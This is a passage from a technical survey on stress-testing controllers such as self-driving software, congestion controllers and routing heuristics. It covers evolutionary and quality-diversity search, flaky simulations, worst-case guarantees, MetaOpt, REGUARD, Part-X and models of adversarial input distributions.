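When the search finds a near miss, it pauses to explore close variants of that test at double the mutation rate. When the score is no better than its average over the last five generations, the search restarts. It generates 1,000 random tests, works out the paths the other vehicles would follow, and keeps the tests whose paths lie farthest from those in every earlier test. Choosing tests this way needs no simulation, which saves time because each simulation run took 3.6 minutes.

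In 20 hours, or roughly 330 runs, AV-Fuzzer found 13 crashes in which Apollo was at fault. Adaptive stress testing with reinforcement learning found 5, and random testing found 1. Li and colleagues sorted the 13 crashes into five types by cause. In one type, a car overtakes Apollo, cuts in closely and slows down, and Apollo hits it from behind because Apollo doesn't anticipate the manoeuvre. A Pony.ai test car had a similar accident with a Tesla in Fremont, California.

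The search ran for another 180 hours and found 46 more crashes, all of the same five types. Over the full 200 hours, the reinforcement-learning method found two of the types and random testing found one. Apollo may have had only five weaknesses on the two roads tested, or the search may have been unable to reach others. Its restarts compare only the paths of the other vehicles, and two very different sets of paths can expose the same mistake.

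### One place for each kind of behaviour

Quality diversity methods build variety into the selection rule. The tester picks a few features of a run, such as the number of bends in the road and the car's top speed, and divides each into intervals to make a grid. The search then tries to fill every cell with the most severe instance of its kind. The best-known version is MAP-Elites, which *DEI* (2026) credits to Mouret and Clune (2015). It repeats four steps:

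1. Pick an instance from the grid and mutate it.
2. Run the system on the result.
3. Measure the features to find the right cell.
4. Store the new instance if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the one already there.

A thousand copies of one crash now compete for a single cell, or a few neighbouring ones. A milder failure elsewhere in the grid survives because it competes only with others like it. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) uses this idea to find varied terrain that is difficult for one walking controller. *QD-MAPPER* (2024) generates maps for testing programs that plan routes for many robots at once, and measures progress by the total score across all cells.

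The difficulty is choosing the features. If a fault appears only in fog and the grid has no axis for fog, foggy and clear versions of a test share a cell, and the grid keeps only the more severe one. But each added axis multiplies the number of cells. Two features with ten intervals each give 100 cells, and four give 10,000. At AV-Fuzzer's 3.6 minutes per run, running one test per cell in the larger grid would take 25 days on one machine.

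### Dynasto

The starting positions and speeds in a traffic test are a short list of numbers, which suits a genetic algorithm, but another driver's behaviour has to respond to what the tested car does, so it calls for a different kind of search. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) search the two in turn in *Dynasto*. They tested two driving programs, both trained by reinforcement learning, on a simulated two-lane highway with one opposing vehicle each.

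They first had to decide which crashes to count. To rule out crashes that the opponent forced, they required it to keep a safe distance when starting a manoeuvre. For an opponent in front, with both cars able to brake at 5 metres per second squared, the distance in metres is

d_safe = (v_f² − v_l²) / 10 + 0.2 v_f + 5

Here v_f is the speed of the car behind and v_l that of the car in front, in metres per second. The middle term allows 0.2 seconds to react. If the tested car is travelling at 25 metres per second and the opponent at 20, the safe distance is 22.5 + 5 + 5 = 32.5 metres.

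A crash is invalid if the opponent cut in or braked at less than the safe distance, or accelerated behind the tested car in the same lane. Temporal-logic rules check this automatically. They apply to the whole run before the crash, so one early unsafe move by the opponent invalidates the crash even if something else caused it.

In the first part of the search, the opponent uses reinforcement learning to learn when to change lanes, speed up or slow down. It earns a small reward for getting dangerously close and 30 points for a valid crash, and it loses points for an invalid one. The search records every valid crash along with the opponent's actions.

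In the second part, a genetic algorithm changes the starting conditions. Each instance has 11 numbers: the position, lane, target lane, heading and speed of both cars, and the index of a recorded crash. The simulator replays the opponent's actions from that crash while the tested car responds to the new conditions. The algorithm discards any new candidate that is nearly identical to an earlier one. The first part uses 3,000 of the 4,000 available tests, and the second uses the other 1,000.

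With the same total budget, Dynasto found about 60% to 70% more valid failures than the learned opponent alone. That opponent had beaten a genetic algorithm that evolved fixed sequences of actions, which had beaten random actions. The genetic algorithm also did better than an earlier learned opponent that could react but was rewarded for any crash, valid or not, so in this case scoring valid crashes mattered more than being able to react.

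### Grouping the failures

After removing near-duplicates, Humeniuk and colleagues had about 200 failures for each driving program. To group them, they turned each run into a list of event codes, one per time step. For example, 0, 0, 6, 0, 7, 999 means that nothing happened for two steps, the opponent cut in, nothing happened for another step, the opponent braked and the cars collided. They measured the difference between two lists by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Changing the second 0 to a 7, for instance, gives a list at distance 1 from the original.

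They then linked each failure to its most similar neighbours, with stronger links for smaller distances. The Leiden algorithm divided this network into groups with many links inside and few between them. This reduced the 200 failures to about 12 patterns. In several, the tested car changed lanes with too little room. In others, it failed to brake for a slowing car, or copied the opponent's lane change and hit the opponent from the side.

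The number of patterns depends on the testers' choices. They tuned the grouping on about 100 failures they had sorted by hand into seven groups. Steps without an event also count toward the distance, so the same crash with a longer pause before the braking looks different. Two crashes with the same visible events end up in the same group even if different faults in the driving program caused them.

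Humeniuk and colleagues also replaced the genetic algorithm in the second part with random starting conditions. The genetic algorithm found significantly more failures on both driving programs, and 31% more on one of them. It found only about 10% more patterns, a difference that was not statistically significant. With a dozen patterns per run and only ten or so repetitions, a real difference of 10% would be easy to miss, but a large one would probably have shown up. The tests were also simple, with two cars in a two-dimensional simulator, and a richer simulator may have more patterns that random starts rarely reach.

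### When a failure does not repeat

Amini and colleagues and Osikowicz and colleagues measured unrepeatable results in driving simulators. Such results cause extra trouble in a search for variety, because a grid keeps the highest score recorded in each cell even if it came from a glitch. Suppose 50 harmless instances fall into one cell and each has a 5% chance of a spurious crash. The chance that at least one of them crashes is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, so the cell will very probably hold a false failure. Rerunning the stored instances from time to time would catch most of these. Glitches can also inflate the number of failure patterns. At the junction where Osikowicz and colleagues saw a car pass safely, crash or get stuck on different runs, a single instance could produce several apparently different failures.

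Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Amini and colleagues found it in 74% of tests in their worst set-up, while *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of failure. The 2022 study left those tests out of its data, but a tester looking for rare failures cannot safely do the same.

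Both the simulator and the controller can cause repeated runs to differ. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) points to physics calculations, image rendering, the timing of programs that run side by side, and controllers that make random choices. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) had already reported significant differences between CARLA runs with the same starting conditions and sequence of events.

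### When evolution is worth its cost

Random tests can all run at the same time, but each generation of an evolutionary search has to wait for the one before, so the search has to find enough extra failures to justify the wait. It did on Apollo, where random testing produced one crash in about 330 runs and AV-Fuzzer produced 13, although a ratio based on a single crash is very rough. On Cart-Pole, a third of random episodes already failed, so there was less to gain, and STARLA found only 1.3 times as many failures as random testing.

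Recent tool competitions don't settle the question for driving. Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues (2025), in *ICST Tool Competition 2025*, compared five tools for self-driving cars, but the tools selected tests from an existing set. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026) did include a random baseline, but it tested an in-car assistant that answers questions from the manual. Studies of training have a different aim but offer some evidence. In *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026), replacing evolved scenarios with random ones cut a driving program's success rate on unfamiliar scenarios from 78% to 57%.

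A few hundred evenly spread random tests are a sensible start. If many fail, grouping those failures is likely to be more useful than evolving more. If none fails but some come close, the near misses can form the first population of an evolutionary search. A tester can then judge progress by how many new failure patterns each day of testing adds. AV-Fuzzer found no new patterns in its last 180 hours, and by then it would have been more useful to run the simulator with a different road, a new set of manoeuvres or a repaired controller.

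## What a search result proves

AV-Fuzzer found five types of crash in Apollo, which shows that Apollo had at least five weaknesses, but it may have had more. Similarly, if any search finds a valid instance with severity s, the worst case s* is at least s, whether the instance came from a genetic algorithm or a lucky guess. A list of runs cannot establish an upper limit on s*, because that limit must hold for every valid instance, including those that nobody has run.

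Even the lower limit is correct only if the severity was measured accurately. When scores vary from run to run, as they did for Ahmed and colleagues, a single bad run can make the lower limit too high.

### One failure among N instances

Suppose a controller fails on one of N instances, and every other instance scores zero. Theorists call this the needle problem. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, a 2018 survey, gives a theorem by Droste, Jansen and Wegener that no black-box method can guarantee an average of fewer than (N + 1)/2 runs to find the failure. Trying the instances in random order, without repeats, achieves this average.

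To see why, suppose the failure is equally likely to be any of the N instances. A method that makes no random choices gets zero from every run until it finds the failure, so it tries the instances in an order fixed from the start. The failure is equally likely to be at any position in that order, so the method needs (1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2 runs on average. A method that makes random choices is a mixture of such fixed orders, so its average cannot be lower. For instances made of n bits, N is 2^n and the average is 2^(n−1) + 0.5. This applies to both hill climbers and evolutionary algorithms, as *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) points out.

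Proving that no instance causes a failure requires testing all N of them. If exactly one of a million instances causes a failure, and it is equally likely to be any of them, then testing 10,000 different instances will miss it 99% of the time.

Most real problems are easier to search. If the score counts how many of the n bits match those of the worst instance, flipping one bit at a time finds that instance in at most n + 1 runs. For 40 bits, that is at most 41 runs instead of half a trillion. But a black-box tester cannot tell from the runs alone which kind of problem they have, because the score may rise steadily toward one fault even when there is a worse, isolated one elsewhere.

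### Why eventual convergence is little comfort

Many evolutionary algorithms are certain to find the worst case eventually. The simplest, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, keeps a single string of n bits. At each step it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well. Any string can therefore turn into any other in one step. The least likely change, flipping every bit, has probability (1/n)^n, so the expected number of steps to the worst case is at most n^n. Doerr (2020), in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics*, notes that this bound is tight because the algorithm is that slow on some problems.

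One example is a trap function, where the score rises with the number of ones in a string, but the string of all zeros scores highest. A congestion test could work the same way, with 40 time slots and one bit per slot that sets whether a burst of competing traffic arrives. The controller performs worse as bursts are added, but with no bursts it hits a bug and stops sending. The search climbs to 40 bursts, and from there the only improvement is to remove all 40 at once.

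| Task, with n = 40 | Expected runs | Time at a million runs per second |
|---|---|---|
| Find a single failure, random order without repeats | 5.5 × 10^11 | 6 days |
| Run every instance | 1.1 × 10^12 | 13 days |
| Find a single failure, (1+1) algorithm | 1.7 × 10^12 | 20 days |
| General limit for the (1+1) algorithm | 1.2 × 10^64 | 4 × 10^50 years |

The algorithm takes about three times as long as random order to find a single failure, partly because it repeats itself. About 37% of its mutations flip no bits.

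*Merging variables* (2019) calls the algorithm extremely inefficient in the worst case but surprisingly productive on many practical tasks. Both can be true because the convergence proof needs only a tiny chance of jumping to the right answer at every step, and doesn't depend on anything that makes the algorithm useful. Doerr describes variants that sometimes flip many more bits, which lowers the general limit to not much more than 2^n, roughly the number of runs needed to try every instance. The score can also stop rising at a minor peak, so a plateau doesn't show that the search has found the worst case.

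### What random sampling guarantees

Random sampling limits how often anything worse than the worst result seen can occur, but not how severe the worst case can be. About 300 independent draws are enough to include at least one of the worst 1% of instances with 95% probability. Including one of the worst 0.1% with the same probability takes 2,995 draws, since 0.999^2,995 is just under 5%. This is the 3/n rule with "worse than anything seen so far" in place of "failure".

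The calculation multiplies 0.999 by itself once per draw, which is valid only if earlier results don't influence later draws. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that this holds for test generators that ignore feedback from the program, but not for search-based ones, which use earlier results to choose later tests. Consider a genetic algorithm that draws 500 instances at random and then breeds 99 more generations of 500. Only the first 500 of its 50,000 runs are independent draws, and they have a 39% chance of including at least one of the worst 0.1% of instances. The other 49,500 could all descend from a few mediocre instances in a region that contains none of the worst. In practice, the search may well find far worse instances than random sampling would, but no general formula guarantees it.

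A tester can have both by reserving 2,995 of the 50,000 runs, or 6%, for independent draws. The worst instance found overall is then at least as severe as the worst of those draws, so the guarantee also holds for it. But the guarantee applies only to the distribution that supplied the draws. For traces from CC-Fuzz's generator, "the worst 0.1%" means the worst 0.1% of that generator's output, which may differ greatly from what occurs on the internet.

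### Proving a maximum with MetaOpt

To put a limit on severity itself, a tester needs a mathematical description of the system. MetaOpt, the analyser mentioned earlier with LENS, works from such a description. *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a way to find inputs on which a fast rule of thumb does much worse than the best possible solution.

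The main example is demand pinning, a rule Microsoft uses to route traffic between its sites. It sends each small demand along its shortest route. Suppose one-way links run from site 1 to site 2 and from site 2 to site 3, each with a capacity of 100, and a longer detour from 1 to 3 has a capacity of 50. The demands are 50 from 1 to 3, 100 from 1 to 2, and 100 from 2 to 3. If the rule counts demands of 50 or less as small, it sends the first demand through site 2, using half the capacity of both links on that route. Only 50 of each of the other two demands then fits, so the network carries 150 in total. Sending the first demand by the detour would let the network carry all 250.

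MetaOpt searches for the demands x that make this gap as large as possible:

maximise H′(x) − H(x) over all valid x

Here H′(x) is the most traffic that any routing can carry, and H(x) is the most that demand pinning can carry. Each is the answer to its own optimisation problem, so the whole problem has two levels, and standard solvers accept only one. If the levels were simply merged, the solver would pick bad routes for demand pinning, because that widens the gap between H′(x) and H(x). MetaOpt therefore adds constraints that are satisfied only by the routes demand pinning would actually choose. H′(x) needs no such constraints, because the solver already maximises it.

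One way to write these constraints relies on duality. Take a single link of capacity 10, a demand d and a flow f. The rule solves the first of these problems, and the second is its dual:

maximise f, with 0 ≤ f ≤ d and f ≤ 10

minimise 10a + d·b, with a + b ≥ 1 and a, b ≥ 0

The value of the second problem is never below that of the first, and the two are equal only when both are solved optimally. Adding the constraint f = 10a + d·b therefore forces f to its true value. If d is 4, the right-hand side cannot fall below 4, so the solver cannot choose a solution in which the rule sends only 1. However, the term d·b multiplies two unknowns, and such products slow solvers down badly. Namyar and colleagues often avoid them by what they call quantising, which allows each demand only a few values, such as zero, the pinning threshold and the maximum.

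MetaOpt can also handle rules that follow steps instead of optimising anything, if constraints can describe the steps. First-fit decreasing, for example, sorts items from largest to smallest and puts each into the first bin with room. For each item, let f_j be 1 if it fits into bin j and 0 if not, and let a_j be 1 if it goes there and 0 if not. The constraints are that exactly one a_j equals 1, and that

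a_j ≤ (f_j + the number of earlier bins without room) / j

If the item fits only into bins 3, 5 and 6, the right-hand sides for the six bins are 0, 1/2, 1, 1/2, 4/5 and 2/3. Only bin 3 reaches 1, so the item has to go there.

The rule under test must be expressible as either a convex optimisation problem, in which every local optimum is global, or a set of constraints. Namyar and colleagues modelled five rules for routing, packing and packet scheduling. One of them, POP, divides demands into groups at random, so they averaged its gap over five random divisions. With too few divisions, the solver found demands that were bad only for those divisions.

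On a network of 197 sites, the gap between demand pinning and the best routing was 33.9% of total link capacity. For POP it was 20.8%. Making the demands realistic by allowing large ones only between nearby sites lowered these figures by half a percentage point or less. For first-fit decreasing, MetaOpt found items that fit into six bins but that the rule packs into eight. In a two-dimensional version, where each item might need both memory and processing power, it found 12 items that fit into four bins but that the rule packs into eight. The best earlier example for four bins had 24 items and made the rule use six. The pattern in MetaOpt's examples led to a proof, by hand, that the rule can need at least twice the minimum number of bins whenever that minimum is above one.

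### When the solver's answer is a proven maximum

Solvers for problems of this kind track the largest gap found so far and an upper bound on the gap for any input. They divide the inputs into smaller and smaller groups and discard any group whose upper bound is below the largest gap found. When the largest gap found equals the overall upper bound, the solver has proven that it is the maximum. If the solver stops early, the upper bound is still valid, although it may be far too high to be useful. A genetic algorithm tracks the largest gap it has found but provides no upper bound.

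Namyar and colleagues report that MetaOpt proved that first-fit decreasing needs eight bins in the worst case when six suffice. This agrees with an earlier theorem that the rule never needs more than 11/9 of the minimum plus 6/9, which is exactly eight when the minimum is six. When the inputs were restricted to at most 14 items, with sizes in multiples of 1% of a bin, MetaOpt's worst case fell to seven.

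Namyar and colleagues describe their gaps, including the 33.9% for demand pinning, as lower bounds because each shortcut in their search can miss worse inputs. The exact version of the problem was too slow for a network of that size, so they quantised the demands and split the network into ten clusters. They searched for bad demands within each cluster, froze those, and then searched the demands between clusters, stopping each solver run after 20 minutes. On a 12-site network where the exact version did run, quantising missed only 4% of the gap for demand pinning and none of it for POP, but there is no such check for the large network.

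The 33.9% therefore has the same logical standing as the best instance from a genetic algorithm. This also means that when LENS matched MetaOpt on demand pinning, it had reached the true worst case only if MetaOpt had solved that problem exactly. The 33.9% was still an impressive find, since the gaps MetaOpt found were 1.7 to 17 times as large as the best from random search, hill climbing or simulated annealing in the MetaOpt paper's comparisons.

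### Verifying a learned controller

Proving a limit for a neural network in a closed loop is much harder. Many networks are built from units that either pass a value on or output zero. A network with 100 such units has up to 2^100 patterns of active and inactive units for one decision, and up to 2^10,000 for a hundred decisions in a row. Verifiers can rule out most patterns without examining them one by one, but the number left tends to grow with the size of the network and the length of the run. Corso and colleagues noted that verifiers could handle small networks but generally not those with millions or billions of parameters.

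The alternative is to approximate, but in a closed loop the approximation errors can build up. Suppose a controller corrects half the error at each step, so that x becomes x − 0.5x. If x starts between −1 and 1, it will be within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. A crude verifier might store only the range of each quantity, −1 to 1 for x and −0.5 to 0.5 for the correction, and not the link between them. Its bound on the size of x would then grow to 1.5 after one step and about 58 after ten, so it would report a possible failure in a loop that is settling down. Better verifiers track how the correction depends on x, but this takes a lot of computation when a neural network computes the correction.

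Verifying a controller also requires a model of its surroundings. In 2026, Hè and colleagues judged it intractable in practice to verify Sage, a learned congestion controller, under realistic conditions. The model would have to include Sage's neural network, the way Linux spaces out packets, the timing of acknowledgements, the queue and the changing link, over hundreds of round trips. They based this judgment on the size of the model, not on an attempt to verify it, but earlier work also suggests that realistic verification is difficult. whiRL, a verifier for learned network controllers, works only within simplified models.

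Verification of hand-written controllers has similar limits. CCAC, a verifier for congestion control published in 2021, looks for network behaviour that would make an algorithm perform badly. According to Ray and Seshan, such formal methods become intractable when the model is more detailed or must cover a long period, as it must to include BBR's occasional checks of the shortest round-trip time. These methods also analyse a model of the algorithm, so they can miss bugs in the real program. For example, if a verifier's model left out BBR's stored byte counts, the verifier could correctly prove that the modelled BBR never stalls as it did in CC-Fuzz's traces, but the real program would still stall.

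### REGUARD's theorem

Hè and colleagues offer a guarantee for REGUARD that requires no model of the controller. Write R(x) for the true regret on instance x, measured against the best policy in a chosen set, and M(x) for the regret that REGUARD measures against the reference it actually ran. Let x* be the instance with the greatest true regret and x′ the one that the search returns. Two errors can separate them:

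- ε, the search error, is how far M(x′) falls short of the greatest M of any instance.
- δ, the reference error, is how far the reference REGUARD ran on x* falls short of the best policy in the set.

The theorem states that

R(x′) ≥ R(x*) − ε − δ

The proof takes three steps. First, R(x′) ≥ M(x′), because measuring against a weaker reference can only understate regret. Second, M(x′) ≥ M(x*) − ε, by the definition of ε. Third, M(x*) ≥ R(x*) − δ, by the definition of δ.

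The first step alone gives the lower limit, which holds however badly the search performs. If REGUARD measures a regret of 60, the true worst case is at least 60, apart from errors in estimating average rewards from a limited number of runs. The other two steps together give the upper limit, R(x*) ≤ M(x′) + ε + δ. With ε = 5 and δ = 10, the worst case would be at most 75, but with ε = 500 and the same δ, it could be as high as 570.

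Hè and colleagues report no value for ε, the amount by which the search fell short of the greatest measured regret. They probably could not, because they would need to know the greatest measured regret, which is what they were searching for. They call it a mild assumption that some ε exists, and it is, because some ε always exists when rewards are bounded, but ε may be large. In their appendix, they state that the theorem is conditional and that no particular learning algorithm is guaranteed to meet the assumption. Elsewhere they are less careful and describe the gap to the true worst case as limited by the quality of the reference policy, without mentioning the search error.

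The reference error, δ, is easier to handle but also easier to misread. If the set of policies contains only BBR, CUBIC and NewReno, and REGUARD runs all three accurately, δ is zero, but the "worst case" is then the worst only relative to those three policies.

REGUARD's results suggest that the search error can be large. For Park, the job-assigning controller, the instances it found increased completion time by 43.5% on average, but the worst increased it by 203.8%. Part of that spread comes from differences between the workloads, but a tester who stopped at a typical instance would still have fallen far short of the worst one found. Repeating a search from different random starts can also reveal search error. If one search reaches a regret of 60 and another reaches 80 on the same set of instances, the first had an error of at least 20. Agreement between the searches is weaker evidence that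 the error is small, because both may have missed the same isolated failure.

### Estimating what remains

Without an upper limit on severity, a tester may still be able to estimate how much the tests have left undiscovered. *STADS* (2018), a framework by the software-testing researcher Marcel Böhme, does this with statistics from ecology. It applies them to fuzzers, which feed huge numbers of generated inputs to other programs, and treats each kind of behaviour they trigger as a species.

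Good–Turing, the basic estimate of the chance that the next input reveals a new behaviour, divides the number of behaviours seen exactly once by the number of inputs. Suppose 12 behaviours occur exactly once among 10,000 independent inputs. Only the 12 inputs that produced them show a behaviour absent from the other 9,999, so the chance that the next input reveals something new is about 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. If any undiscovered bug would show up as a new behaviour, the chance that the next input triggers one is no more than about 0.12%.

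This too depends on independent draws. A fuzzer that breeds from its best inputs gets better at reaching new behaviours as it runs, so an estimate based on its earlier inputs can be too low. *STADS* found this bias in a run of the fuzzer AFL, but the bias shrank as discoveries slowed. *Assurances in Software Testing* suggests measuring the bias during testing by comparing earlier predictions with what the fuzzer later found. It also proposes adapting a correction that ecologists use when they search more thoroughly around places where they have already found something. As of 2018, nobody had developed such corrections for search-based testing.

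AV-Fuzzer's last 46 crashes were all of the five types it had already found. If these crashes had been independent draws, the chance that the next one would be of a new type would be below about 6%, with 95% confidence. But the search derived many of its tests from earlier ones, so the crashes were not independent and may have repeated known types only because the tests were similar.

### Dividing the instances into regions

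*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) addresses what a tester can conclude when the budget runs out and the search has found no failure. The method tries to classify every part of the space of instances as safe, failing or undecided, using the robustness margin ρ, which is negative when a run fails.

1. Start with one box that contains all the instances, and run the system at points spread across it.
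2. Fit a Gaussian process, a surrogate that predicts ρ at every point along with the uncertainty of each prediction. Run more tests where a low ρ looks likely, and update the surrogate.
3. Estimate the lowest and highest plausible values of ρ in the box. If even the lowest is positive, classify the box as safe. If even the highest is negative, classify it as failing.
4. Otherwise, cut the box into smaller ones and repeat.

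Part-X keeps running some tests in classified boxes and reopens a box if the new results cast doubt on its label. At the end, it reports where the failing boxes are and what share of the total volume they fill.

Pedrielli and colleagues also limit the error within each box. With probability at least 1 − α, the share of a box that has the wrong label is at most

(ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1) / n

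where n is the number of runs in the box and p is a probability taken from the surrogate. With α = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the limit is about 18% for 100 runs and 2.2% for 1,000. For comparison, 100 independent draws from the box without a failure would give a limit of about 3% by the 3/n rule, with no surrogate at all. The formula comes from learning theory, where results of this kind normally assume independent draws. Part-X deliberately chooses some of its points to look for failures, so it is not obvious that the formula applies to them.

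The guarantee also depends on ρ varying smoothly within regions and on the tester already knowing the right surrogate settings for how quickly ρ varies. In practice, the tester has to estimate those settings from the same runs. If a narrow failure lies between the tested points, the surrogate will predict a safe margin there with high confidence. This is the needle problem again, and Part-X deals with it by assuming that no needle is narrower than the surrogate's settings allow.

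A region's share of the volume can also differ from its probability under the natural distribution P. A failing region that fills 0.1% of the box might never occur in ordinary use, or it might contain conditions the controller operates in every morning. If every side of the space is halved, the number of boxes doubles with each added dimension. Ten dimensions give 1,024 boxes, which take 102,400 runs at 100 runs per box, and 40 dimensions give 2^40 boxes.

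For instances described by a few numbers, Part-X can also classify regions using only the runs that another tool, such as a genetic algorithm, has already made. The regions left undecided show where the genetic algorithm ran few tests, and the tester can run more there.

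## Models of an adversary who biases the problem distribution

A failure that occurs once in a million runs under the natural distribution P can become much more common if the conditions that cause it become more frequent or if someone creates them deliberately. A tester may therefore want to know how high the failure probability could rise. This requires some limit on how much the distribution can change, because an unrestricted adversary could present the worst instance every time.

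### From random draws to the single worst instance

Suppose an adversary picks a biased distribution Q from a set of permitted ones, and chance then draws the instance from Q. The tester wants

the maximum of E_Q[s(X)] over all permitted Q

where E_Q is the average when X is drawn from Q. If P is the only permitted distribution, this is the ordinary average case. If every distribution is permitted, it is the worst case s*, because the adversary can put all the probability on the worst instance. The models below lie between these extremes.

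Distributionally robust optimisation means making decisions that perform well under the worst distribution in a set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

The adversary can stand for an unpredictable environment as well as a deliberate attacker. *Can noise have power?* quotes an exchange in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains that theorists assume a hostile environment because "we don't presume to know which distribution over inputs" it will produce. A congestion controller, for example, may face both an attacker who times bursts of traffic against it and a change in the ordinary mix of traffic when a new video service opens.

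### Planning ahead or reacting

An *oblivious* adversary knows how the controller works but must fix its whole plan before the run starts. An *adaptive* adversary chooses each move based on what the controller has done so far. The adversary in CC-Fuzz is oblivious because its traces are fixed plans, while the learned opponent in Dynasto is adaptive because it reacts to the car.

If nothing in the run is random and the adversary can choose the exact instance, it gains nothing by reacting during the run, because it can work out the controller's responses in advance and plan its own moves around them. This is why a fixed list of packet times was enough to catch BBR in a vulnerable state. If the run involves randomness, a fixed plan cannot anticipate when the controller will be vulnerable. Suppose an autopilot is badly tuned 1% of the time, at unpredictable moments, and fails only if a gust arrives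 then. An oblivious adversary with one gust succeeds 1% of the time. An adaptive adversary that can see the tuning waits for a bad moment, and on a long flight it almost always succeeds.

*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) discusses a problem where the difference is just as stark. It resembles assigning patients one at a time to two groups in a medical trial while keeping the groups balanced on n characteristics. Each patient is represented by a vector of n numbers with Euclidean length at most 1. The algorithm adds each vector to a running total or subtracts it, so as to keep every entry of the total near zero.

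An adaptive adversary sends a vector of length 1 at right angles to the current total, so by Pythagoras the total's squared length grows by exactly 1 whether the algorithm adds or subtracts the vector. After T patients, the total has length √T, so at least one of its n entries has an absolute value of √(T/n) or more. With four characteristics and 10,000 patients, that is an imbalance of at least 50. Against an oblivious adversary, a known algorithm keeps the imbalance to the order of log(nT).

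The right adversary model depends on whether the controller's surroundings respond to it. Other drivers respond to a car, and competing senders respond to a congestion controller, but weather does not respond to an autopilot's tuning.

### Contamination

The contamination model, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, gives the adversary a fixed share of the instances:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εA

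With probability 1 − ε, nature draws the instance as usual. Otherwise the adversary draws it from any distribution A. The best choice of A is always the worst instance, so the highest average severity is (1 − ε)E_P[s(X)] + εs*. The highest failure probability is

(1 − ε)p + ε

provided that some valid instance always makes the system fail. The average severity is harder to use, because it depends on s*, which a search can bound only from below.

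A similar model limits the *total variation distance* between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If that distance is at most r, the adversary can move probability mass r from harmless instances to failures, raising the failure probability from p to as much as p + r.

### A cap on the density ratio

Another model lets the adversary make any instance more common, but by no more than a factor k:

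Q(x) ≤ kP(x) for every x

The failure probability can then reach at most kp, or 1 if kp is larger. If severity is graded, the adversary does best by multiplying the probabilities of the worst instances by k, working down the ranking until the total reaches 1. These instances make up the worst 1/k of P, so the highest average severity is the average over that fraction. In finance, this quantity is called the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level α = 1/k. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same equivalence starting from CVaR, which it expresses as an average under a distribution that can raise any outcome's density by at most a factor of 1/α.

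With a cap of k = 20, a tester can run 10,000 random instances, sort them by severity and average the worst 500.

Haghtalab and colleagues study the same cap using a *σ-smooth* adversary, which can choose any distribution whose density is at most 1/σ times that of the uniform distribution. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) notes that its results for such adversaries also hold when any known distribution replaces the uniform one. Using P as that distribution gives the cap above, with k = 1/σ.

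A cap also limits an adversary that reacts to the controller. If k = 1,000, one can sample from Q by drawing from P repeatedly and accepting each instance x with probability Q(x)/(1,000P(x)), which the cap keeps at or below 1. This accepts one draw in 1,000 on average, and the chance of accepting none out of 10,000 is about 0.005%. So an instance from the adversary is almost always one that 10,000 draws from P would have contained, even if the adversary chose Q after watching the controller. Haghtalab and colleagues base their proofs on a similar link between the adversary's instances and a larger set of random ones.

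The link works well when the dangerous instances form a fixed set. If p = 10⁻⁶, each instance from this adversary fails with probability at most 0.001, so a sequence of 100 contains a failure with probability at most 10%. But in the trial problem, the dangerous vectors change with the running total. Haghtalab and colleagues showed that an adversary with a cap of 20n²T² can still force an imbalance of the order of √(T/n). They reduced the imbalance to the order of log²(nT/σ) only by also requiring that the vectors favour no direction.

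### A limit on relative entropy

Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P by averaging the logarithm of their ratio:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)) ≤ r

With natural logarithms, the measure's unit is the *nat*. According to *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), it is the most widely used measure of its family in robust optimisation. Unlike the cap, it allows a very large ratio on a few instances if the average stays small.

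The worst distribution under this limit is an *exponential tilt* of P:

Q_λ(x) = P(x)e^(λs(x)) / Z, where Z = E_P[e^(λs(X))]

Each unit of severity multiplies an instance's probability by e^λ, and dividing by Z makes the total 1 again. To see why no other distribution does more damage, substitute this formula into the definition of relative entropy. For every Q,

λE_Q[s(X)] = D(Q‖P) − D(Q‖Q_λ) + ln Z

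Relative entropy is never negative, so the right-hand side is at most r + ln Z. Setting Q = Q_λ makes D(Q‖Q_λ) zero, so the tilt reaches that value if λ is chosen so that D(Q_λ‖P) = r. Kuhn and colleagues give the more general formula behind this, which Donsker and Varadhan published in 1983.

### One failure in a million

Suppose a controller fails on one natural instance in a million, and severity is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Under the limit on relative entropy, the highest failure probability q solves

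q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = r

The table compares the three models, and repeats the calculation for a controller that fails a thousand times less often:

| Model and budget | Highest failure probability if p = 10⁻⁶ | Highest failure probability if p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Cap, k = 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Contamination, ε = 0.001 | 0.001001 | 0.001 |
| Relative entropy, r = 1 nat | 0.095 | 0.059 |

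The cap and contamination models give almost the same risk at p = 10⁻⁶ only because of the budgets chosen. Making the controller a thousand times more reliable lowers the risk a thousandfold under the cap but hardly changes it under contamination, where almost all of the risk comes from the adversary's share. An engineer could reduce that risk only by removing every failing instance or reducing the adversary's share.

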